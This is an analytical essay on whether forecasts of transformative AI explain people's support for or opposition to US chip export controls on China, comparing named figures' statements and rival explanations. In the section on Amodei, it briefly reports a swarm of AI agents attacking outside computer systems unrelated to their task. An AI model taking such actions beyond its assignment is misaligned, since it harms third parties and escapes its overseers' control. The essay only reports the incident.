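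Sullivan and Feldman recommend maximum controls only for World One. They generally advise deciding which world is most likely, testing each policy against it, and preparing for the most dangerous worlds even if they seem unlikely. They favour policies that work in several worlds or that a government can reverse. Sullivan supports strict chip controls elsewhere, but this article does not endorse them in general.

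The framework also doesn't contain a timeline, since its first question is whether superintelligence will come, not when. Someone who expects it in 2028 and someone who expects it in 2060 could both choose World One. The second person could also choose World Five for the next few decades, because the plateau need not last forever. Dates matter because they affect which answers will still be true when superintelligence arrives. If China learns to make good chips by 2040, a person who expects superintelligence in 2060 should probably plan for World Three, even though catching up is hard today.

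The answers also depend on policy. Sullivan and Feldman point out that export controls make catching up harder, and that Beijing's decision to race depends partly on how fast it thinks AI is progressing. So one person could support controls to turn World Three into World One, while another could oppose them for fear that they would convince Beijing it has to race, turning World Two into World One.

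### Whether the leader pulls away

*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for the strongest form of a decisive lead. A country with this advantage could get its way in every area of power, including military and economic, and could keep that position indefinitely. A small initial lead might be enough to gain this advantage if better AI speeds up the research that leads to the next AI.

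The lead might then produce new weapons. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) collects several such predictions. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks the military advantage would be decisive even against a country with nuclear weapons. Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors compare a country with the only superintelligence to the Spanish invaders who overwhelmed the Aztecs.

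These predictions require more than powerful AI. Suppose AI improves through a series of levels, and the United States reaches each level a few months before China. That lead gives it a decisive advantage only if, at some level, its AI can overpower a country whose AI is one level behind. Otherwise the United States has to get several levels ahead. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that getting that far ahead is harder than advocates of racing assume, because the country that is behind can steal the leading model or sabotage the leader's data centres. AI companies can't currently keep out the best government hackers.

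*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) also predicts that competitors will reach rough parity within months of each advance. If so, the value of being first is limited to what a country can do before the others catch up.

China's strategy also seems to assume that AI will improve steadily. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a post by Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, describes the strategy, drawing mostly on conversations with people who follow the subject. By this account, China accepts that its models will be one to two years behind for perhaps a decade while it builds up its chip industry, and tries to put its slightly worse AI into robots, drones and factories faster than the United States does. This plan is sensible if AI keeps improving steadily, in which case the American lead could matter very little. But the same lead could be decisive, and the plan disastrous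 for China, if American AI crosses some threshold to superintelligence while China's is still approaching it.

Even a person who expects AGI by 2028 may not expect such a threshold. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) allows that superintelligence might develop slowly after AGI, which would give countries time to adapt. The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan sees AI's effects as a long process. A forecast of AGI is mostly about the invention of new methods, which Narayanan distinguishes in *AI as Normal Technology* from the development of useful products and from diffusion, when people adopt the products and change how they work.

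Slow adoption can turn a short timeline into an argument for selling chips. Suppose AGI arrives in 2028, but factories and armies need until 2045 to reorganise around it, and China catches up in chips in 2036. The controls would then cover only the early years, when AI has done little for anyone, and China would have its own chips by the time most of the benefits arrive. China also has other strengths that denying it chips can't fully offset. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* notes that it accounts for 54 percent of the world's industrial robot installations and adds more electricity capacity each year than all other countries combined.

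Sullivan (2026), however, expects a long contest and still wants controls. In *The Tech High Ground*, he says that the competition "has no end date" and that relaxing the controls on advanced computing would give away one of the most decisive advantages that America and its allies have. He can hold both views because he doesn't think the controls caused China's drive to make its own chips, which Chinese leaders had already made a top priority. If China would have built its chip industry at the same speed anyway, controls have few long-term drawbacks and bring some benefit in every year that they hold China back. So he disagrees with critics such as Castro much more about how China responds to controls than about when AI will arrive.

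Belief in a decisive lead can also count against controls, because it strengthens Thompson's worry that China might use force before it falls too far behind. *Against racing to AGI* predicts that states in such a situation would consider both sabotage and military strikes. In The Cognitive Revolution's interview *Jake Sullivan on Navigating AI Uncertainty and Managing Competition with China*, host Nathan Labenz compared China's position to Japan's before it attacked Pearl Harbor, when an American embargo had cut off Japan's oil.

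Sullivan replied that people who make this comparison also tend to say the controls don't work, and that these two claims are hard to reconcile. He added that he had seen no sign that Beijing felt it had to go to war over chips. His first point is a good one against anyone who makes both claims, but a person who thinks the controls work very well and that AI will soon be decisive can consistently worry about an attack. For that person, a shorter timeline increases both the benefit of controls and the danger of an attack.

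### Whether chips matter more for training or for running models

If the main purpose of controls is to stop China from training a leading model, their success depends on how many chips China can use for that one model. CSIS estimated that by the end of 2025 the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips and China 4.6 million. But the largest American training runs at the time used about 100,000 chips, or about 2 percent of China's estimated total. Chinese chips are weaker on average, so matching those runs would take a larger share, but China could still do so by concentrating its chips in one place. CSIS thought China could possibly keep up as American training runs grew to 300,000 or 500,000 chips.

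That becomes much harder if a single leading model needs millions of chips by 2030, as CSIS expects on current trends. China might then have to devote most of its chips to one model.

This reverses the usual connection between timelines and controls. If the decisive model is trained in 2027, China may be able to gather enough chips to build its own despite the controls, whereas controls could keep China from competing if that model comes in the early 2030s. A person who cares only about training might think controls are more useful on a somewhat longer timeline, as long as the number of chips needed grows faster than China's supply. If Chinese chip production grows faster than the number needed, the usual connection holds again.

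If running models matters more, the total number of chips matters most. Labenz noticed that the public case for controls had moved in this direction. At first, he said, supporters wanted to keep chips out of advanced weapons. Later they wanted to stop China from building leading models, and by the time of the 2025 interview, they hoped the United States could run ten times as many AI workers as China.

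That last aim fits a short timeline much better than the aim of stopping China from training a model. It also makes sense if China can copy American models, because China would still need chips to run them. This is one reason chip controls keep some value in World Three when catching up is easy because of copying.

The value of a tenfold advantage depends on what the models are used for. Planning routes for a fleet of drones might need a fixed amount of compute, and once China has enough, additional American chips make little difference. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* describes Chinese labs' efforts to get more performance out of limited compute, which would help them meet any fixed requirement sooner.

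AI research can always use more compute because there is always another experiment to run. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that more compute allows more experiments, which produce better algorithms, and that this cycle will speed up as AI does more of the research itself. American laboratories can also copy Chinese methods for saving compute, so those methods don't necessarily close the gap. Someone who expects AI to automate AI research soon therefore has less reason to distinguish between compute for training models and compute for running them, and would value a large advantage in either.

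The emphasis on running models raises a moral objection that can turn some people against controls. Labenz asked whether the United States was now trying to deny Chinese people an AI doctor. Sullivan said that this was neither the aim nor, in his view, the likely effect. He added that Chinese technology companies have such close ties to the military that the United States can't sell them chips for medicine and be sure they won't use them for weapons. That may be true, but controls that limit how much AI China can run will affect hospitals as well as the army. Someone who would accept that harm to stop one dangerous model might not accept it to slow an entire economy, however soon they expect transformative AI.

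### Losing control or losing to China

The argument so far depends on the assumption that winning the AI race is good for the winner. People who worry most about *loss of control*, where humans can no longer reliably direct or stop AI, don't take this for granted. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses a formal model to show that even a purely self-interested country can prefer a joint moratorium on superintelligence when the harm from uncontrolled superintelligence exceeds the expected benefit of supremacy. A person who thinks AI will arrive in 2028 and will probably escape control has little reason to care which country builds it first.

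Such a person might still support controls, because a country with a large lead can slow down without falling behind. Anthropic expects transformative AI by 2028 and wants the United States to have a lead of 12 to 24 months. It argues that in a close race, companies would release models with less testing and governments would hesitate to regulate them. The Institute for Progress (IFP) similarly recommends tighter equipment controls to give the United States more time and leverage to manage the risks of automated AI research.

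Nick Marsh, a visiting fellow at the AI safety centre Constellation, describes a more deliberate version, called Plan B or "burn the lead", in *Early US policy priorities for AGI*. The American government would build a lead of at least a year and then use that time to work on alignment, the problem of making AI reliably do what people intend.

Chip sales could easily make Marsh's plan, which requires a one-year lead, impossible. Alexander estimates that a tenfold compute advantage over China gives the United States a lead of one to two years. On the same scale, a twofold advantage would give it only about four to seven months. Alexander cites an IFP projection that large chip sales could reduce the American advantage in newly added compute to about twofold. By comparison, he thinks the safety laws under discussion would add 1 to 2 percent to the cost of training a model, which would reduce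 a tenfold advantage to about 9.8-fold. For people who want to use a lead to work on safety, chip controls therefore matter far more than the cost of the safety rules.

This argument holds only if the lead is long enough and someone uses it to work on safety. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group, doubts that a year or two would be enough. He told 80,000 Hours in July 2026 (*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*) that solving alignment would probably take more than a year, and that even a decade probably wouldn't be enough if only humans did the research. His median forecast for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028. If he is right about both, even the lead that Anthropic hopes for would run out before anyone had solved alignment.

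His group, AI Futures Project, therefore proposes a different plan in *AI 2040*, which recommends that the United States and China act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In the interview, Kokotajlo explained that the plan would let other companies and countries catch up, because he considers it dangerous for a few people to control far more powerful AI than everyone else. The plan would give up the lead that chip controls are supposed to create.

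Marsh, who worked closely with the group, is "very uncertain" whether export controls help or harm, and says that opinions within the group vary. Controls deny China compute, which is useful if the two countries end up racing, but they also encourage smuggling and Chinese chip production. Both can make a later agreement harder to verify, because each country has to know where the other's chips are. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) therefore includes ways to find existing AI chips.

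Controls also affect how much each country wants an agreement. If China expects to lose the race, it has more reason to negotiate and the United States has less. Marsh therefore thinks controls may help if China is the reluctant party, but could prevent a deal if both countries are nearly ready to make one. Two people with the same short timeline and fear of losing control of AI could reach opposite conclusions about export controls because they disagree about which government would be harder to persuade.

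Another option is to sell chips with conditions. Marsh prefers controls that allow exports of chips with built-in verification. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would let countries import the best chips if they joined an international safety regime and followed its rules. China could then earn access to chips it can't buy today, and the rules could be enforced by withholding them. This is close to the leverage strategy Winter-Levy described, but it is also a reasonable policy for someone who expects superintelligence very soon.

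Others who fear loss of control think the race that matters is between American companies. If one company is a few weeks ahead of another, putting their Chinese competitors two years behind instead of one won't make either feel much safer about slowing down. Controls might even speed up the American race. While AI chips are scarce, many of the chips Nvidia can't sell to China will go to American data centres, where companies can use them to develop the next model.

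Supporters of controls can reply that no American government will restrain its own companies if it thinks China is about to overtake them, so a secure lead has to come first. Kokotajlo would regulate American companies first and then invite China to match the rules. He suggests, for example, requiring AI companies to use 80 percent of their compute to serve customers, leaving only 20 percent for research and development. Because Chinese progress depends largely on American progress, he expects that slowing the United States would also slow China. He says the government should "either enforce or repeal" the export controls.

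## Who fits the pattern and who does not

If timelines determine views on chip export controls, people who expect transformative AI soon should support the controls and people who expect it late should oppose them. Comparing named people's statements on both questions shows which combinations of views exist and what reasons people give for them. The comparison needs strict rules because almost everyone in this dispute has said something about AI progress that could be mistaken for a timeline.

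A timeline is "short" here if the person thinks transformative AI, AGI or the full automation of AI research will probably arrive within five years of their statement, and "long" if they expect it to take at least ten. A person is "for" controls if they want to keep or tighten American limits on selling finished AI chips to China, and "against" if they want to loosen them. Each entry needs a dated statement in the person's own words or a bill they introduced, and is marked "unclear" if there is neither. Saying that AGI isn't imminent does not make a timeline long, because the person could expect it in 2030 or 2070.

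### Amodei and Anthropic

Dario Amodei is the clearest example of the pattern. In January 2025, after DeepSeek's R1 had led many people to doubt the controls, he argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that they mattered more than ever. He guessed that better methods cut the cost of reaching a given level of AI ability by a factor of about four each year. But companies spend the savings on training smarter models, so efficiency doesn't reduce their demand for chips. He thought DeepSeek's low costs were roughly on this trend, since its V3 model performed nearly as well as American models seven to ten months older.

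Amodei expected AI that is smarter than almost all humans at almost all things to require millions of chips, and to arrive most likely in 2026 or 2027. He thought American companies would have the chips, but China could get them only if the controls failed, because its own chips would not be competitive any time soon. Smuggling couldn't supply enough. DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips, which cost around $1 billion, and purchases a hundred times that size are much harder to hide. If China did get millions of chips, Amodei feared that it would put more of its talent and money into military uses than the United States would. If it didn't, the United States and its allies would have a temporary lead, which they might make permanent by using AI to build better AI.

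Much of this depends on the date, because if the same AI arrived in 2045, China would probably have good chips of its own by then. But Amodei, the clearest example of the pattern, also gave a reason for controls that holds on any timeline. He argued that the Chinese government has violated human rights and behaved aggressively abroad, and would be harder to restrain if it matched the United States in AI.

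Semafor reported that in January 2026 Amodei thought powerful AI could be two years away and again included chip controls among his remedies. By September he wanted the whole industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that progress had become drastically faster since about the summer because AI was helping to build its successors. He was also alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computer systems unrelated to their task. He thought an extra year or two of work on alignment could greatly reduce the danger.

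According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei argued that a slowdown must not let Beijing overtake the United States and its allies, and he backed limits on both chips and chipmaking equipment. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) described the international part of his plan as safety talks with China "while also holding the line on export controls". In 2025 he had wanted controls so that democracies would win the race to powerful AI, and by 2026 he also wanted them so that the United States could slow down without losing its lead.

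The slowdown may be less risky than he fears. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese models are six to seven months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if Chinese labs couldn't follow American advances so closely. Slowing the American labs would therefore slow the Chinese ones too. Limiting American labs' compute would shrink their lead but probably not eliminate it, so the United States might not need an agreement with China before regulating its own companies.

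That conclusion depends partly on China's shortage of chips. Suppose a lab's advantage depends on how many doublings of compute it is ahead. An American lab with ten times as much compute as its Chinese rival is about 3.3 doublings ahead, and would still be 2.3 ahead after giving up half its compute. An American lab with only twice as much would lose its entire advantage. The estimate therefore weakens the case for waiting for Beijing's agreement, but not the case for controls.

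Jack Clark, who co-founded Anthropic with Amodei, fits the pattern too. At the end of August 2025 he wrote on X that powerful AI was on track to be buildable by the end of 2026. In testimony to a House committee that June, he had called for strong controls, partly because the data centres used to train leading models could otherwise move overseas, as the production of solar panels and batteries had (Clark, 2025). Someone who expected AGI in 2050 could equally make that argument, because it is about keeping an industry.

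Later that year, Chhabra (2025) testified to the Senate for Anthropic that advanced chips and chipmaking tools were the most significant factor the United States could control in keeping China from closing the gap. But several people from one company are not independent tests of the claim, because they work together and a company's witnesses usually present its policy.

### What Huang meant by AGI

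Jensen Huang seems at first to contradict the pattern. In March 2026, the podcaster Lex Fridman asked Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, when AI might be able to run a company worth a billion dollars, suggesting five, ten or twenty years. Huang answered, "I think it's now. I think we've achieved AGI." Taken literally, that is the shortest possible timeline, yet Huang wants to sell chips to China.

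Huang's timeline is unclear because he was using "AGI" in a very narrow sense. Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*, notes that nobody can agree on what the term means. TechSpot quotes Huang's caveat that Fridman had said "a billion" but hadn't said "forever". In Lockwood's longer transcript, Huang says only that it is "possible" for an AI system to run such a company. An AI that launched one hugely popular app and went out of business a few months later might pass this test, but it would be far from doing most intellectual work as well as people.

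His interview with Dwarkesh Patel the following month is more useful. Patel brought up Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software. He argued that American labs had reached this level first because they had more compute, and that this lead gave American companies time to fix the flaws before China had a similar model. Patel said China would eventually be able to make all the chips it wanted, but there were "these few critical years".

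Huang asked which year was critical. When Patel said the next few, Huang replied that in that case it was important for the world's AI models to run on American technology during those years. He accepted a short timeline for the sake of argument and still wanted to sell the chips.

Huang's reason was that China already has enough compute for the dangers Patel described. He said China has plenty of energy and empty data centres with power already connected, so it can use large numbers of older chips in place of a few good ones. Controls would then do little except push Chinese developers onto Huawei's chips, and the models they built for those chips would spread to other countries. In the break-even formula, that makes the benefit *B* close to zero and the long-run loss *L* large, so the threshold is close to 100 percent and hardly any AI timeline could justify controls.

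The evidence doesn't support such a low value for *B*. Huang himself told Patel that the United States has 100 times as much compute as anywhere else. ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever* estimates more carefully that the United States had the equivalent of more than 30 million H100 chips in October 2026. China had the equivalent of about one million in chips of its own design and could use almost another million in data centres in Southeast Asia, not counting the Nvidia chips it had imported. That may well be enough to train a model like Mythos. But Patel also worried about how many copies China could run, since a million AI hackers are more dangerous than a thousand, and Huang had no good answer.

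Patel also asked how Nvidia's chips could be good enough to keep China dependent on them if China could do the same things without them. Huang said that people who can't get the better product use the one they can get. This is true, but it means the controls leave Chinese companies with worse chips. Huang's argument about long-term losses is stronger. He also didn't ask for unrestricted trade, and said the United States should have the best chips, have more of them and get them first.

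### Sacks, Krishnan and the close race

David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, posted an argument against the "Doomer narratives" about AI on August 9, 2025, two days after OpenAI released GPT-5. Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reproduces the whole post. Sacks wrote that people had predicted a "rapid take-off", in which the leading model would improve itself and leave its competitors far behind. Instead, he argued, the leading models were about equally good, their makers kept overtaking each other, and each model was developing its own strengths. He called AGI "overhyped".

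Sacks was mainly rejecting the idea of a decisive lead, and he did not say when AGI would arrive. Someone could agree with him and still expect five American companies to build AGI in the same month of 2028. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) also quotes him acknowledging that the situation could change.

His evidence also has little bearing on chip controls. The American companies that kept overtaking each other could all buy large numbers of advanced chips, so their close competition doesn't show how well a company would do if it couldn't buy them, which is the situation the controls are meant to create.

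Sriram Krishnan, then the senior White House policy adviser on AI, went further, writing on X after GPT-5's release that the notion of imminent AGI had been a harmful distraction and was now "effectively proven wrong". He did not give a date either. One disappointing model might reasonably rule out AGI in the next several months, but it cannot rule it out in 2028. American Kahani's *Sriram Krishnan Departs the White House* (2026) reports that he announced in June 2026 that he was leaving.

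Yet Sacks also talked about AI as a close race. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes him as saying that the United States is "only six to nine months ahead of China", so every month counts. In January 2026 he warned that pessimism about AI could make America lose the race (Fortune, 2026). He was arguing against regulating American companies. But if every month counts, a chip ban that delays China by three months should be worth about as much as deregulation that speeds up the United States by three months.

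A person can avoid this conclusion by thinking that controls don't delay China, or by defining winning differently. Selling chips to a rival makes little sense if winning means building the most powerful AI first, but every chip Nvidia sells in China helps if winning means that most of the world uses American technology. Trump seems comfortable with both definitions. According to The Indian Express, he told Huang by phone in September 2026, in front of an audience, that "whoever wins AI wins" and that fears of AI taking over were a hoax. Nine months earlier, he had agreed to allow sales of H200 chips to China in return for a 25 percent cut.

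Sacks's and Krishnan's policy entries are unclear under the rules. They worked for an administration that loosened controls, but advisers don't always agree with the president, so working for it doesn't show that they opposed controls.

### Supporters who give no date

Brian Mast, a Republican congressman from Florida, introduced the AI Overwatch Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced in January 2026. Esposito and Sergi (2026) explain in *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft* that the bill follows the rules for congressional oversight of arms sales. Congress would have 30 days to review a licence to sell advanced AI chips to a foreign adversary and could block it. The government would have to refuse licences for any chip more powerful than the H200. A member of Congress can support the bill because they see advanced chips as military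 equipment, even if they have never thought about when AGI will arrive.

Matt Pottinger, a China specialist, was deputy national security adviser in Trump's first administration. In January 2025 he and Amodei wrote *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage*, an opinion piece in The Wall Street Journal. It predicted that by 2027 AI would likely be smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields of science and engineering. It also called for strong export controls, so Pottinger fits the pattern, as Amodei does.

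Pottinger warned Congress that selling the H200 would "supercharge Beijing's military modernization", according to Esposito and Sergi. He mentioned nuclear weapons design, cyber warfare, autonomous drones and surveillance. None of these requires AGI, so he could give the same warning even if he thought AGI was 30 years away.

The economics writer Noah Smith makes a similar case in Noahpinion's *America's chip export controls are working*, quoting an argument he first published in December 2024. The United States probably can't manufacture as much as China, he says, so it needs better weapons to offset having fewer, and all modern weapons depend on chips. This argument is weaker for missiles and fighter jets than for AI, because many of the chips in weapons are older types that China can produce in large numbers. The controls cover the far more powerful chips in data centres. Smith's best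 argument is that AI itself is becoming a weapon, for instance in swarms of autonomous drones.

That is still a forecast, although a less demanding one than a forecast of AGI. Someone might expect autonomous drones to decide battles by 2028 and AGI to take until 2060. A survey limited to AGI would record this person's long timeline but not the forecast behind their support for controls. Patel's "critical years" were similar, because he was talking about AI that could already find software flaws.

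Jake Sullivan likewise supports controls without naming a year. Nick Brown, a co-founder of the Center for Technology and Statecraft, a think tank, looks about ten years ahead. In *The Lithography Lever* he argues for ending sales to China of immersion lithography machines, the most advanced type of DUV machine. China imported about 90 a year in 2024 and 2025, nearly two-thirds of ASML's exports of these machines. At that rate, China could nearly match the United States in AI chipmaking within a decade.

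A ban could preserve the American advantage into the 2030s, which Brown hopes would give the United States more time to deal with increasingly powerful AI. This time frame fits the earlier conclusion that new equipment controls should appeal most to people who think transformative AI may arrive in the 2030s. To favor a ban for this reason, Brown only has to think that such an arrival is likely enough to be worth preparing for.

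### Short timelines without support for controls

The strongest argument for opposing chip controls if AI timelines are short comes from the *security dilemma* in international relations. When one country acts to protect itself, a rival may see this as preparation for an attack and respond in kind, leaving both less safe. Chip controls could set off this reaction just when the two countries most needed to cooperate on AI safety.

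Beijing's response to Amodei's essay lends this some support. He had proposed slowing AI down and eventually coordinating with China, but Exame's *A 'guerra fria da IA'* (2026) reports that the state newspaper Global Times called the essay a Cold War manual that used safety as cover for containing China. But a Chinese state newspaper would probably condemn chip controls regardless of their effect on the chances of cooperation. The two governments also agreed on some safety measures while the controls remained in place. In a footnote to his November essay, Amodei praises the White House for setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

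It is hard to find a prominent person who clearly both expects AI very soon and wants to loosen the controls. Daniel Kokotajlo comes close. His median forecast for automated AI research is the end of 2028, but his position on the controls, "either enforce or repeal", doesn't put him on either side. Nick Marsh is undecided too.

David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told The Indian Express that he wants an "immediate, indefinite, international moratorium" on building more powerful AI. With that goal, he could oppose chip controls as an obstacle to an agreement with China, or support them because limits on chips would be one of the few practical ways to enforce such an agreement.

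### Where the long timelines are

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, both computer scientists at Princeton, have the clearest long timeline of anyone discussed here. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* predicts that AI will transform the economy and society over decades. If they fit the pattern, they would oppose chip controls, and the essay treats limits on hardware exports as an example of "nonproliferation", an approach to AI risk that they criticise. They would rather make society better at coping with dangerous AI than try to stop people from getting it. But this criticism concerns safety, and someone could accept all of it and still want to deny chips to the Chinese military, so it does not establish their position on China.

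Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who writes the newsletter ChinAI, questions the reasoning that connects AI timelines to chip export controls. In ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, he disputes Anthropic's assumption that transformative AI will arrive in two years and that only actions taken before then will decide the competition. He points out that Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, had predicted 2026 or 2027, while the company now says 2028.

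If forecasters always say the critical period is the next two years, their forecasts can justify new controls indefinitely without ever coming true. But moving a forecast from 2027 to 2028 is a small change, and it doesn't make the original argument wrong. A Lawfare critique of Leopold Aschenbrenner's prediction of AGI by 2027 raised the broader worry that if superintelligence were really so close, governments could use it to justify almost anything, including taking over AI labs and shutting out foreign researchers.

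Opponents of controls rarely say when they expect advanced AI to arrive. Ben Thompson and Daniel Castro oppose the limits on finished chips because of the effects they expect on Taiwan and the American chip industry. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argues that controls may speed up Chinese AI by forcing engineers to use computing power more efficiently. People who think the controls don't work have little reason to say when they would have been most useful.

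### Why the list cannot measure a correlation

Under the rules, the positions look like this.

| Person | Timeline | Limits on finished AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Short: most likely 2026–2027 (January 2025) | For (January 2025; November 2026) |
| Clark | Short: buildable by end of 2026 (August 2025) | For (June 2025) |
| Pottinger | Short: likely by 2027 (January 2025) | For (January 2025) |
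| Kokotajlo | Short: median end of 2028 (July 2026) | Unclear: enforce or repeal (July 2026) |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Long: over decades (2025) | Unclear |
| Ding | Unclear: doubts the two-year window (2026) | Unclear: doubts the case for tightening (2026) |
| Sacks | Unclear: no rapid take-off (August 2025) | Unclear |
| Krishnan | Unclear: AGI not imminent (2025) | Unclear |
| Huang | Unclear: AGI is here, in a narrow sense (March 2026) | Against (April 2026) |
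| Thompson | Unclear | Against (2025) |
| Castro | Unclear | Against (2026) |
| Sullivan | Unclear: competition has no end date (2026) | For (2026) |
| Smith | Unclear | For (December 2024) |
| Mast | Unclear | For (January 2026) |
| Brown | Unclear: plans for the 2030s (October 2026) | Unclear, but for equipment controls (October 2026) |

Only Amodei, Clark and Pottinger have a clear entry in both columns, and all three have short timelines and support controls. Amodei and Clark co-founded Anthropic, and Pottinger signed his forecast jointly with Amodei. Nobody on the list clearly combines a long timeline with opposition to controls, which is the other half of the pattern people describe.

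Counting an unclear timeline as "not short" allows a fuller comparison of the nine people whose views on export controls are clear.

| | For controls | Against controls |
|---|---|---|
| Short timeline | Amodei, Clark, Pottinger | Nobody |
| Long timeline or no clear date | Sullivan, Smith, Mast | Huang, Thompson, Castro |

A list like this can disprove a claim about everyone. Sullivan, Smith and Mast support controls without publicly predicting early AGI, while Kokotajlo expects AI very soon but does not clearly support controls.

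The correlation between timelines and policy views among these nine people depends largely on who was chosen. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that timelines predict policy perfectly, it is 0.5, which would be impressive in a proper survey. But adding just two people who expect AI soon and oppose controls would reduce it to 0.1. Adding ten more members of Congress who resemble Mast would instead reduce it to 0.19, and counting Amodei, Clark and Pottinger as one person would alone reduce it to 0.35.

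The missing dates also bias the evidence, because people who think the timeline matters for policy are more likely to mention one when they discuss chips. Public statements therefore overrepresent people who reason as the claim predicts. Readers can't tell from Mast's bill whether he expects AGI in 2028 or never. To measure the relationship, a researcher would have to choose a group before knowing its members' views, such as every witness at a series of congressional hearings, and ask each member for the probability that a clearly defined kind of AI will arrive by each of several years. The researcher would also have to ask separately about finished chips, rented chips and chipmaking equipment to avoid misclassifying people like Thompson and Brown.

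## Rival explanations and how to tell them apart

Suppose a researcher asked everyone in a group chosen in advance the same questions and found that people with short timelines support chip controls much more often than people with long ones. Timelines would then predict policy views, but they might not cause them. The same pattern could come from commercial interest, a general attitude to China, a professional community that teaches both beliefs, or people choosing a forecast to suit their policy.

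A rival explanation has to account for both people's AI timelines and their views on export controls. Fear of Chinese spying may make controls more popular, but if it is equally common among people with short and long timelines, it can't explain why the two groups differ on controls.

### Commercial interest

Chip sellers lose customers under export controls, while American model developers face weaker Chinese rivals and may find chips easier to buy. Companies largely split this way over the GAIN AI Act, a bill that would make chip companies meet American demand before exporting to countries under an arms embargo, such as China. Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic, which all need huge numbers of chips, backed the bill and Nvidia opposed it, according to The Decoder's *Tech giants push for priority chip access through new export restrictions*. The three supporters also liked a clause that would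 loosen the limits on their own exports by letting "trusted entities" export chips without a licence, as investingLive's *Amazon, Microsoft back bill curbing Nvidia's China chip exports* (2025) reports.

Both sides also spend heavily on lobbying. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* reports that Nvidia's spending rose sevenfold in 2025, to $4.9 million. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $1.97 million and Nvidia $1.25 million, according to Issue One's *Lobbying disclosures reveal big tech spends more than $226,000 per day*. But these totals cover much more than chips. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that Anthropic also lobbies on cybersecurity and AI safety standards. Personal access may matter more than either company's spending. Phenomenal World (2025) credits Jensen Huang's own lobbying with persuading Trump to lift a ban on selling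 China the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier rules.

Commercial interest could also shape what companies say about timelines. A developer that needs billions of dollars from investors has a reason to say that powerful AI is near, and it also benefits from controls. Nvidia is in a more awkward position because it wants investors to expect enormous demand for AI but wants officials to treat its chips as ordinary products. The writer Leighton Woodhouse thinks Huang plays down the dangers of AI because a salesman gains nothing if people think his goods are weapons. Commercial interest explains quite well why developers combine short timelines with support for controls, but less well why opponents of controls would have long timelines.

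Financial interest also cannot explain the views of people with nothing to sell. *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness of U.S. AI*, from the think tank CSIS, criticises the bill for restricting even older chips that, in its view, do not threaten national security. Financial interest may also result from a forecast, since a person who expects AGI soon is more likely to start or join a company trying to build it.

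The most informative cases are those where self-interest and timelines predict different views. If self-interest determines views, a developer with short timelines would support limits on chip sales to its Chinese rivals but resist limits on its own data centres abroad. Cloud companies would care less about a bill like the GAIN AI Act once chips were plentiful, even if nobody's AI forecast had changed. An engineer who left Nvidia and sold her shares would become more favourable to controls without changing her mind about AI.

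### A general attitude to China

Winter-Levy (2024), in *The AI Export Dilemma*, places supporters of the controls in a "long lineage of national security hawks" who have tried to preserve American advantages in militarily useful technologies. Someone in that tradition can want to keep chips from China for the same reason they would want to keep jet engines from it. CSIS's *Mapping the future of U.S. China Policy* reports a survey in which over two-thirds of thought leaders in the United States, Asia and Europe supported banning Huawei and other Chinese firms from their 5G mobile networks, a position that doesn't depend on when AGI might arrive.

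In *Under Pressure*, Cerny and Truex (2024) surveyed 495 American foreign policy professionals, most of them at think tanks. People who wanted to contain China quickly tended to see its military modernisation as a serious threat and to favour restricting Chinese students' access to American universities. A single scale of confrontation accounted for 38 percent of the variation in answers. A person's general attitude to China is therefore a good guide to their views on specific policies, but it leaves most of the differences unexplained, and even the hawks disagreed about whether American forces should defend Taiwan.

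It is less clear why hawks would have short timelines. They may have picked them up from colleagues, or they may like a forecast that makes their case more urgent. Without such a link, hawkishness would raise support for controls among people with short and long timelines alike.

A researcher can separate the two explanations by asking people about restrictions on China that have nothing to do with AI. Someone who supports chip controls out of hostility to China should also want Huawei kept out of 5G networks, and should want to keep the chip controls even if AGI is decades away. Someone who supports them because she expects AGI soon should want to deny China computing power for a few years, but she has no special reason to turn away Chinese students, and may even want the best of them to work in American laboratories.

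### A shared professional community

People often pick up several beliefs at once from their colleagues. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, citing a WIRED report, traces the October 2022 controls to a few people whose careers had overlapped at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, and the White House science office. One of them, Jason Matheny, had studied threats to humanity's survival at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Two others, Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan, became White House technology advisers, and Chhabra later testified to the Senate for Anthropic.

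This shows that the people behind the controls knew one another, but not when they expected AGI. Transformer reports that key officials became increasingly concerned about AGI after the release of ChatGPT, when the controls were already in force.

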